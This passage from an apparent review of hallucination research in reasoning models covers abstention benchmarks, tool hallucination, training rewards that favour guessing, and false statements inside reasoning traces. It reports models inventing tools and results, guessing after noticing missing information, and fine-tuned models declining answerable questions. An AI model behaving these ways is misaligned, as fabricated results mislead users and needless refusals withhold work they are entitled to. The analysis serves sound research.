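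Accuracy also counts "I don't know" as a failure. The distilled Qwen2.5-32B answered 7.4 per cent of SimpleQA correctly, against 9.7 per cent for its base model. The reported figures don't rule out that the distilled model declined half the questions while the base model answered all of them. In that case, the distilled model would have given 43 false answers per hundred questions and the base model 90.

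### Loops and mismatches

Yao and colleagues then examined wrong answers for two faults. The first is flaw repetition, in which the trace repeats the same mistaken idea in different words, sometimes until the model runs out of space. When asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated slight variations of one false quotation and never gave an answer. The second is a mismatch between trace and answer. On the Red Hot Peppers question, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace but answered "Fred Hager". The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names were wrong.

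Among wrong answers on TriviaQA, both faults were more common in DeepMath-Zero (14.7 per cent flaw repetition and 4.3 per cent mismatch) than in GLM-4-Z1-32B (5.8 and 1.0 per cent). A distilled Qwen model had more flaw repetition (17.9 per cent) but few mismatches (1.7 per cent). These faults explain only part of DeepMath-Zero's 20-point loss. It got 65.6 per cent of TriviaQA wrong, so the two faults affected at most $0.656 \times 0.19$, or 12.5 per cent, of all questions. Even if the model would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, more than 7 points of the loss would remain unexplained.

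Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in questions about internet protocols. When the model hallucinated about material it had probably seen in training, it went back over earlier claims in its reasoning 9.3 times on average, compared with 4.4 times when it answered correctly. Uncertainty could cause both the rechecking and the errors, so the counts alone don't show that rechecking does harm. Lu and colleagues also edited traces to correct false claims, but this reversed the hallucinated outcome in only 22.5 per cent of cases.

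### Calibration and the probe

Yao and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the share of its ten sampled answers that agreed. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) of GLM-4-Z1-32B was 0.026 lower than its base model's, about the same size as its gain in accuracy. DeepMath-Zero's ECE was 0.042 higher than its base model's. Since its accuracy fell by 20 points, its average confidence must have fallen too, by about 16 points if it was overconfident throughout. This means its answers varied more, rather than settling on the same false ones.

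Qwen3-14B's result is more worrying because its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.110 to 0.183 even though its accuracy on TriviaQA was 1.7 points above its base model's. Lower accuracy can't explain that increase, so this model probably did become more confident without good reason.

The paper's numbers don't support its further claim that a probe of the model's internal state could no longer predict which questions the distilled and RLVR-only models would get right. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a mistake in the table. If the figures are correct, the probe for DeepMath-Zero was right 34.4 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for always predicting "wrong".

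### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, blame the reward. They used three tests: TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, and the part of HaluEval in which a model picks the factual answer from two candidates. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for non-reasoning and reasoning models, with Li and Ng's own method in the last row:

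| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → distilled Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → distilled Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base → step-level rewards | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |

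DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests, although it did better on both of Yao and colleagues' tests. These results could both be right, because a model can recall more facts and still repeat more popular myths. The distilled models' scores are harder to believe. Guessing between two answers gives about 50 per cent on HaluEval, so a score of 11.6 per cent suggests that many outputs were unreadable or unfinished and counted as errors. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen comparison is also flawed, because DeepSeek built the distilled model from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, but the table compares it with the general chat model.

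Li and Ng give three theoretical reasons why a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer could cause hallucination. First, when right answers are rare, most samples cause no update and a few cause large ones. If an answer is right 1 per cent of the time, the standard deviation of the update is about ten times its average. Second, the model must keep trying unlikely answers, or it may never find the right one. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets a reward of 0, so training does not correct it.

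These arguments better explain why a model might fail to learn a right answer than why it would give more wrong ones than before, since a model that gets no training signal doesn't change. They also can't explain the worst scores in the table, because the distilled models learned by imitation and had no such reward.

The remedy is more convincing than the diagnosis. An automatic checker compares each sentence of the trace with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question, and gives it a score $f$ of 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average score becomes part of the output's reward. If $A$ is the resulting advantage, meaning how far the output's reward lies above or below the average of its group, the tokens in each sentence receive

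$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} f\,|A| & \text{if } f \neq 0 \\ A & \text{if } f = 0 \end{cases}$$

Training therefore makes a sentence less likely if the reference passages contradict it and more likely if they support it, whether or not the final answer is right. Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data throughout training, on both HaluEval and mathematics. It also beat a version that added the factual scores to the total reward but did not adjust individual sentences. The method needs reference passages for each training question, and it gives no credit for a true sentence that the passages don't mention.

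### Memorising false statements

Without such a check, training rewards false sentences in a trace when the final answer is right. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models learn these sentences as facts. In the paper's illustrative example, a model is asked a question whose answer is Mount Everest. It first says the mountain is in Arizona, then retracts this and answers correctly. The whole output earns a positive reward, so training also makes the tokens about Arizona more likely.

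They trained six open models of up to 30 billion parameters with GRPO on TriviaQA, and on questions about a collection of articles and short books called QuALITY. From outputs with right answers, they extracted false statements and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement among the options. If a model produced the statement $h$ at training step $p$, its memorisation score is

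$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) - a(M_p, h)$$

where $a(M_j, h)$ is 1 if the model at step $j$ picks the false statement and 0 if not, and $T$ is the last step. In practice they tested eight checkpoints instead of every step.

The score averaged 4.83 points for false statements from rewarded outputs, and 0.17 for false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set. The effect appeared in all six models on both datasets and lasted through a second pass over the data. A common penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the effect by only half a point. Scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in each model.

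Memorisation was strongest on the hardest questions, and the GRPO formula suggests why. If a share $s$ of the outputs for a question are right, each right output has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}$$

This value is 2.65 when one output in eight is right and 0.38 when seven are. Training therefore reinforces a false statement in the only right output seven times as strongly as one in any of seven right outputs.

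Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. Models picked it 7.2 points less often after training had rewarded the false statement. The researchers describe this as a loss of abstention, but the test also measures whether the model recognises the statement as false.

Picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the figures don't directly measure how often the models would give false answers. The models also improved at the original task, by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 on QuALITY over two passes. Because the control statements came from different questions, some of the gap could come from training on a question, regardless of the reward. Comparing rewarded and penalised false statements about the same question would settle this.

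The experiment covers reinforcement learning, but ordinary fine-tuning on traces also makes every token of a trace more likely, including any claim that the teacher model makes and then withdraws. A filter that checks only the final answer does not remove these claims. Whether student models memorise them in the same way remains to be tested.

### Known facts, wrong answers

A language model can know all the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a test for this called TrapQA. Most of its questions describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then add one fact that rules out one of them. The model must choose between the two names. Two separate questions check whether it knows the deciding facts about each person.

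Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning chose wrongly on 23.9 per cent of the 2,925 questions, and in 61 per cent of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. Given written profiles of the two scientists, it was wrong on only 0.2 per cent. The table shows how more reasoning changed the error rate when models saw only the names:

| Model | All questions | Questions where the model knew both facts |
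|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 → 6.2 | 19.0 → 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 → 10.6 | 34.5 → 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 → 10.3 | 7.9 → 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 → 3.2 | 2.0 → 2.6 |

Reasoning removed most of Claude's and DeepSeek's errors on questions where the model already had the facts. This is plausible, because reasoning lets a model write down each fact before comparing them. It made little difference for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have raised its scores. All four models are now weaker than the best available. The experiment also varies how much the models reason when answering, not how they were trained.

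Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are frequent in training data and outweigh the deciding fact. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to get there too. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from particular associations, such as between a person and an award, rather than from fame alone, since models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They couldn't inspect the models' training data to check.

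Reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on TriviaQA, reasoning corrected 11.7 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers and turned 7.5 per cent from right to wrong. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, a Qwen3 model correctly answered Australia without reasoning, but answered the United Kingdom after reasoning. Chance accounts for part of both percentages, because the model samples its answers and two direct attempts would also sometimes differ.

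Their remedy, mixed-mode advantage regularisation, changes which outputs GRPO compares. For each question, the model produces six outputs with reasoning and two without, and all eight go into one group. A right answer earns 1 and any other answer earns −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Suppose the direct answers are right and the six reasoned ones are wrong. In a group containing only reasoned outputs, every reward would be −1 and the model would learn nothing. In the mixed group the average is −0.5, so each reasoned output falls 0.5 below it and each direct answer lies 1.5 above. More generally, if $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ are the average rewards with and without reasoning, $\alpha$ is the share of reasoned outputs, and $R$ is the reward of one of them, its advantage before scaling is

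$$A = (R - \mu_T) + (1-\alpha)(\mu_T - \mu_N)$$

The second term is negative when reasoning does worse than answering directly.

Before training, Qwen3-8B with reasoning averaged 27.6 per cent on six factual tests. It averaged 27.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 29.6 after training with the mixed groups. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 22.8, 23.3 and 25.5. All of this training used questions on which reasoned and direct answers had clearly differed. With random questions, the mixed groups gave Qwen3-4B almost no improvement, so the method depends on finding cases where reasoning matters. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, and their reward scores an admission of ignorance the same as a false answer, so the training may have made the models better at guessing.

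### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

Kalai and colleagues explain why some guessing is hard to train away. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. But a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. The researchers argue that a base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent wrong.

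Later training could teach a model to decline these questions, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one may give partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong one. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

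$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the penalty is 3, though the paper prints 2. The same scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where they would make declining better than a weak guess. Tests built from unanswerable questions measure abstention more directly.

Developers' reports on recent models describe both kinds of outcome, but often without enough detail to compare them. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but that Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of in "a surprising number of cases". Two Stanford researchers said in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the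 company ran its evaluations.

Models that know more don't always make fewer errors, according to reports that count errors separately from refusals. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, which makes its net score slightly lower. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, ranked first for factual recall on AA-Omniscience, an independent test, but 15th on its "non-hallucination rate".

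That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it can make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, and declines 2, has a rate of 80 per cent. A model that answers 30 correctly and 21 incorrectly, and declines 49, has a rate of only 30 per cent, even though it makes more than twice as many errors.

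The most complete figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported on in April 2026. It answered 70.2 per cent of SimpleQA Verified correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that report. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments, scored 4.6 per cent on the same test with reasoning, so findings from small models may not apply to models with so much more factual knowledge. On a deliberately hard test in 12 languages, Mythos Preview answered 12.1 per cent of questions wrongly and expressed uncertainty on 55.2 per cent. At most 32.7 per cent of its responses were therefore right, so at least 27 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong.

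## Questions without answers and tools that do not exist

Sometimes the right decision is not to answer or act. Researchers test whether models make this decision by giving them questions that no one could answer from the information provided, and tasks that need a tool they don't have.

### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets into a test with more than 35,000 questions. They sort the unanswerable ones into six types:

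| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows yet | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | The current audience score of a television series |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Who is the most innovative inventor today |
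| Underspecified context | The text omits a needed fact | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text says only that both saw an adviser |
| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament |

Some failures on this test are more serious than others. Giving a date for Orwell's *Tom Sawyer* is plainly a hallucinated decision, while naming an inventor is closer to giving an opinion.

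The researchers took existing mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. All that remained of one problem was the question of how fast the top of a ladder slides down when it is 3 metres above the ground, without the ladder's length or any other speed.

A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. Saying "I don't know" counts, and so does asking for clarification, correcting a false premise or answering with clear caveats. The main score is recall:

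$$\text{abstention recall} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions on which the model abstains}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

Kirichenko and colleagues also report that precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of a sample. However, the judge's prompt includes the correct abstention label for each question, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the judge relied on the label, it would overstate every model's performance.

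### Reasoning models and their starting points

The main comparison is between two models trained on reasoning traces and the instruction-tuned models they came from. One is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The other is s1.1, a successor to the model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 long traces.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
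|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Both models became slightly more accurate but much worse at abstaining. Recall fell by 20 and 28 points, which average to the paper's headline figure of 24 per cent.

Reinforcement learning lowered recall much less than trace fine-tuning did in the one series of models where Kirichenko and colleagues could isolate its effect. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The last stage, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, lowered recall from 0.53 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Kirichenko and colleagues present this as a surprising loss, though it is small.

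On the ladder problem, s1.1 wrote in its trace that the ladder's length wasn't given. It then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, and chose one of the four options. The judge found many more expressions of uncertainty when it read the traces as well as the answers. The models had often written down what was wrong with a question and then answered it anyway.

The way the researchers ran the reasoning models may exaggerate the loss. They stopped each trace after 4,000 tokens and added the words "Final Answer", which encourage a definite answer. They did not add these words for the instruction-tuned models.

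There is also no control model trained on the same questions with answers but no reasoning traces. Training questions in mathematics and science nearly always have answers, so a model could learn from them never to abstain, with or without traces. The missing-cost task from Yamin and colleagues includes such a control, and the models trained to reason were worse at noticing the missing cost than those trained to answer briefly.

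### More reasoning, and reasoning switched on and off

Kirichenko and colleagues also capped s1.1's reasoning at five lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention recall did not improve on the edited grade-school problems and fell on a second set of unanswerable word problems. The distilled Llama model showed a similar pattern on the science and harder mathematics questions. OpenAI's o1 did not show this pattern. Its recall on the science questions was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high, and it barely changed on the two mathematics sets.

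The researchers suspect that rewarding definite answers during training causes the decline. That can't be the direct cause for s1.1, which was trained only to imitate another model's reasoning traces, though it may have learned to give definite answers from those traces.

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model separates the effect of reasoning from that of training. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) did this with 13 models, using questions about the video game Minecraft. The test has 700 answerable questions and 300 about features that the game's wiki documented only after 31 March 2025. In the main condition, the model also gets five passages from an older copy of the wiki. One question is how much protection copper horse armour gives. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper, so the model should reply that it lacks the information.

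With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points, when the true figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no basis for saying that the item didn't exist. The judge in *AbstentionBench* might well have counted the reply as an abstention, since the judge's instructions allow a model to challenge a question's premise.

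Without the wiki passages, reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average. The drop was statistically significant in eight of the 13 models, and no model had a significant rise. Many of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the finding changes if denials count as abstentions. With the passages, the effect depended on the model. Reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's correct abstention rate from 35.0 to 63.4 per cent but lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 83.3 to 65.0. Reasoning can evidently help a model check whether a document contains the answer, but it can also lead the model to justify giving an answer that the document doesn't contain.

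### Do the models notice?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models often recognise that a question is unanswerable but fail to act on this. They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for instance by removing a key fact. They prompted the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

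Failures took two forms. Sometimes the model invented the missing fact and gave an answer. At other times it went round in circles until it ran out of tokens, which the researchers call cognitive fixation. The table gives percentages for three of the models on 284 unanswerable problems, before and after the remedy described below:

| Model | Correct abstention | Invented answer | No conclusion | Accuracy on answerable problems |
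|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 27.8 → 15.7 | 55.3 → 23.4 | 61.9 → 60.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 25.0 → 14.8 | 53.9 → 11.3 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 16.6 → 12.4 | 36.3 → 12.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |

Before the remedy, the model never reached a decision in about two thirds of the failures, so those failures were not hallucinated decisions. A low abstention rate can therefore overstate how often a model makes things up. The distinction also matters for *AbstentionBench*, where forcing an answer after 4,000 tokens could produce a guess from a model that would otherwise have kept reasoning without end.

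To test whether the models had detected that a question was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that never reached a conclusion, the model could correctly abstain when interrupted. The share was lower for traces that ended in an invented answer. When asked at the same points to explain why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but that request reveals that the question has no answer, so the first result is better evidence. Even the first result may overstate detection, because a long trace gives the model many chances to say "I don't know" at least once.

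The researchers also trained a probe to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the model's internal state. By the end of the trace, the probe was right more than 80 per cent of the time for most models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the internal state contains the information, but not that the information is missing from the written trace. If the trace already contains a sentence such as "the problem doesn't specify the length", the probe may only be picking up what the model has written.

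The remedy uses the same probe and leaves the model's weights unchanged. After each stretch of reasoning, the probe estimates the chance that the question is unanswerable. If the chance is above a threshold, the program inserts a warning that information may be missing and an instruction not to guess, and cuts the reasoning short. Correct abstention rose by 24 to 53 points across the five models, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by less than 3 points.

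The warning matters more than the early stop. With the early stop alone, Qwen3-8B's rate of invented answers rose from 16.6 to 30.3 per cent, and both distilled models also invented more answers. Stopping a model that keeps repeating its reasoning makes it decide, but often without support for the decision.

The remedy may not carry over to other settings. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tried it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a more varied set of questions. Correct abstention stayed at 79 per cent, and the model declined a third of the answerable questions. They had already instructed the model in the prompt to stop if information was missing, so the warning may have added little.

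### Can developers simply train abstention?

All these results may arise because the models were never taught to abstain. If so, developers could fix this by including unanswerable questions in training. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They first compared six reasoning models, most of them newer than those in *AbstentionBench*, with their instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning models again did worse at abstaining relative to answering. They typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the trace, then carried on.

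The researchers' reward, called SURE, makes carrying on costly. If a trace has $n$ sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $\text{acc}$ is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. If the trace never mentions missing information, the last term is zero. Suppose the model notices the missing ladder length in sentence 5. If it abstains after sentence 6, it earns 0.92. If it abstains after sentence 20, it earns 0.63, and if it guesses after sentence 20, only 0.13. A guess with no mention of the gap earns 0.5, so among wrong outputs the reward favours those that never raise the problem. Any correct abstention still earns more than 0.5.

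About 60 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable. SURE made the traces of four small models 44 per cent shorter on average and raised abstention by 14.7 per cent according to the paper's abstract, or 17.5 points according to its results section. But a reward for correct decisions alone, with no term for efficiency, raised abstention more on the *AbstentionBench* questions. These are averages for the 4-billion-parameter models, in per cent:

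| Reward | Abstention: subjective or false premise | Abstention: other types | Accuracy: subjective or false premise | Accuracy: other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46 | 69 | 64 | 72 |
| Correct decisions only | 73 | 85 | 56 | 69 |
| Correct decisions, with a length penalty | 73 | 84 | 57 | 64 |
| SURE | 61 | 77 | 66 | 72 |

So reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models worse at abstaining if abstaining can earn a reward, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring implies. SURE has the advantage of keeping accuracy on answerable questions at its old level, possibly because it also penalises needless talk of missing information on those questions. However, all the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gains could be smaller on other questions.

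A model can also learn to abstain far too often. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned for abstention. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, abstained correctly on 89.3 per cent of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. But it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones. Out of 1,000 questions, training prevented about 160 unsupported responses, but the trained model declined about 395 questions that the wiki could answer. The search had failed to find the right passage for at most 63 of those, so the model declined about 330 questions even though the passage it needed was in its prompt.

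All three fine-tuned models correctly abstained more often, but they also answered fewer of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved them along the existing trade-off instead of improving it. However, a model can abstain well while giving up far fewer answers. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning off, abstained correctly on 83.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7 per cent of the others. It may have had a slight advantage because it also helped to check the questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly on 87.7 per cent and attempted 78.7 per cent.

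### Missing and irrelevant tools

For a model working as an agent, holding back can mean not calling a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 296 tools in two settings. In one, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model fails if it makes up a tool and its output, or if it uses the irrelevant tool. Another language model judges the responses.

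In the first setting, a model might reasonably take the user's word that the tool exists, but that doesn't excuse inventing a result. In the second, reasoning models are prompted to think and then "conduct function calling", which may discourage them from declining. The rates without any tools are therefore easier to interpret.

The researchers ran four experiments. The table gives the rates of tool hallucination in per cent, apart from those for the mathematics experiment, which the paper only plots:

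| What changed | Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on tool tasks, with reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 → 90.2 | 54.7 → 100 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 7B | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 8B | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Reasoning switched on | Qwen3-8B | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Reasoning switched on | Qwen3-32B | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |
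| Reinforcement learning on tool tasks, without reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 → 41.4 | 54.7 → 63.6 |

In the first experiment, reinforcement learning taught the model to reason and then call tools. Its reward on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate rose to nearly 100%. This isn't so surprising if the training tasks always came with the right tool, because declining to call a tool would never have earned a reward.

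In the second experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the model without tools, using reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Both hallucination rates still rose as training went on. The model's internal states on mathematics questions stayed close to the original (a similarity above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), but on tool questions the similarity fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. Training on mathematics had evidently changed how the model processed unrelated requests. The researchers attribute the rise in hallucination to the reinforcement of confident reasoning. They didn't train a model on the same problems without reasoning, so practice on questions that always have an answer could also be responsible.

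The third experiment includes the only results on trace fine-tuning, and they are weak evidence. Hallucination without tools was 40 points higher in the distilled Qwen model than in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 34 points higher in the distilled Llama model than in its chat counterpart. But these are the same mismatched pairs that Li and Ng compared. Neither distilled model started from the chat model it is compared with, so both may have had much less training in declining requests before the trace fine-tuning.

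The same experiment switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, with no change in training. When no tools were available, reasoning added four hallucinations in 296 cases for the smaller model and 11 for the larger one. The only large effect was on the smaller model when it had an irrelevant tool. Even with reasoning on, both models invented tools far less often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without reasoning. This suggests that how a model is trained can matter much more than whether it reasons.

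The fourth experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. Yin and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on tool tasks with the same data and settings, but had the model call tools without first writing a reasoning trace. Hallucination without tools rose by only 7 points, compared with 55 points with reasoning. However, this model also learned much less, with its reward rising only from 0.22 to 0.28. The extra hallucination may therefore come from learning to use tools well, which reasoning made possible, rather than from the reasoning itself. Comparing this model with an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning model that had the same reward would help settle this.

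The tool training with reasoning did not cause a general decline in following instructions. Scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points after the training, and the score on a separate tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at those tests would have concluded that the agent had improved.

The increase in hallucination after tool training was hard to reverse. When no tools were available, instructing the model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered its hallucination rate only from 90.2 to 87.5 per cent. DPO, which trained the model on pairs of honest and hallucinated responses, lowered the rate to 55.8 per cent, still above the 34.8 per cent measured before tool training. It also cut the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable, but one round of DPO on one model isn't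 enough to establish that.

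## False statements inside the reasoning in medicine and chemistry

The tests of abstention and tool use score a model's final action. A model can also make something up in its reasoning trace and still reach the right decision. Such a statement is a trace hallucination, which is different from a hallucinated decision. Researchers can tell the two apart most easily when they can check each statement against a record, such as a scan or a molecular structure. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about medical images, and *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did it for chemistry. Three of the examples below come from these two papers, and the ladder comes from *AbstentionBench*.

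| | Supported decision | Hallucinated decision |
|---|---|---|
| No false statement in the trace | A model sees bright fluid in a brain scan, recalls that fluid is bright in T2-weighted MRI, and names that type of scan | A model notes that a question omits the ladder's length, then picks an answer anyway |
| False statement in the trace | A model describes nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none, then outputs the right molecule | A model reports a broken thigh bone that the X-ray doesn't show, then blames the wrong muscle |

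Both studies score decisions as right or wrong, which is only a proxy for whether the input supported them.

### Finding where a medical error starts

Yang and colleagues took 7,031 questions from four collections of medical images and had a large model, Qwen3.5-Plus, write a reference trace for each. Every trace has three stages: what the image shows, what medical knowledge the question requires, and how the two combine into an answer. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, kept only the traces that had all three stages and supported the correct answer. A trace with a false description can still pass this filter if it supports the correct answer.

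The second model then judged each stage of the traces from 11 other models. Two people with medical backgrounds checked a tenth of the data and agreed with 90 to 92 per cent of its stage labels, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

Yang and colleagues look for the source of an error by replacing one stage of a model's trace with the reference version and having the model continue from there. The X-ray in the table shows a teenage athlete's pelvis, with a small piece of bone torn off where a thigh muscle called the rectus femoris attaches. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a fracture of the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone near the hip, and attributed the injury to the gluteus medius. It gave the same answer when it received the correct medical knowledge but kept its own description. When it received both the correct knowledge and the correct description, it identified the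 rectus femoris. The published case doesn't include the result with the correct description alone, so the false description may have been the only cause of the error.

Replacement also keeps an early error from lowering the scores of later stages. The judge scores the description as the model wrote it, the knowledge the model recalls when given a correct description, and the final reasoning it produces when given correct versions of both the description and the knowledge.

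The main source of error depends on the questions. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, giving models correct descriptions raised accuracy by an average of 15.5 points, and giving them correct knowledge raised it by 4.6. On MedXpertQA, which has harder, expert-level questions, the gains were 13.8 points from descriptions and 33.4 from knowledge. When given both, eight of the 11 models had an error rate below 10 per cent in their final reasoning. The error rate for descriptions was between 26 and 66 per cent across all 11.

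These gains probably overstate the harm from false statements. The reference knowledge for the hip question lists where each candidate muscle attaches, which also shows the model which facts matter. A model that had written nothing false but had left out that list would benefit too. On MedXpertQA, 22 per cent of right answers became wrong when the model was given a correct description, though random variation between samples probably explains part of this.

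### What training on the traces repaired

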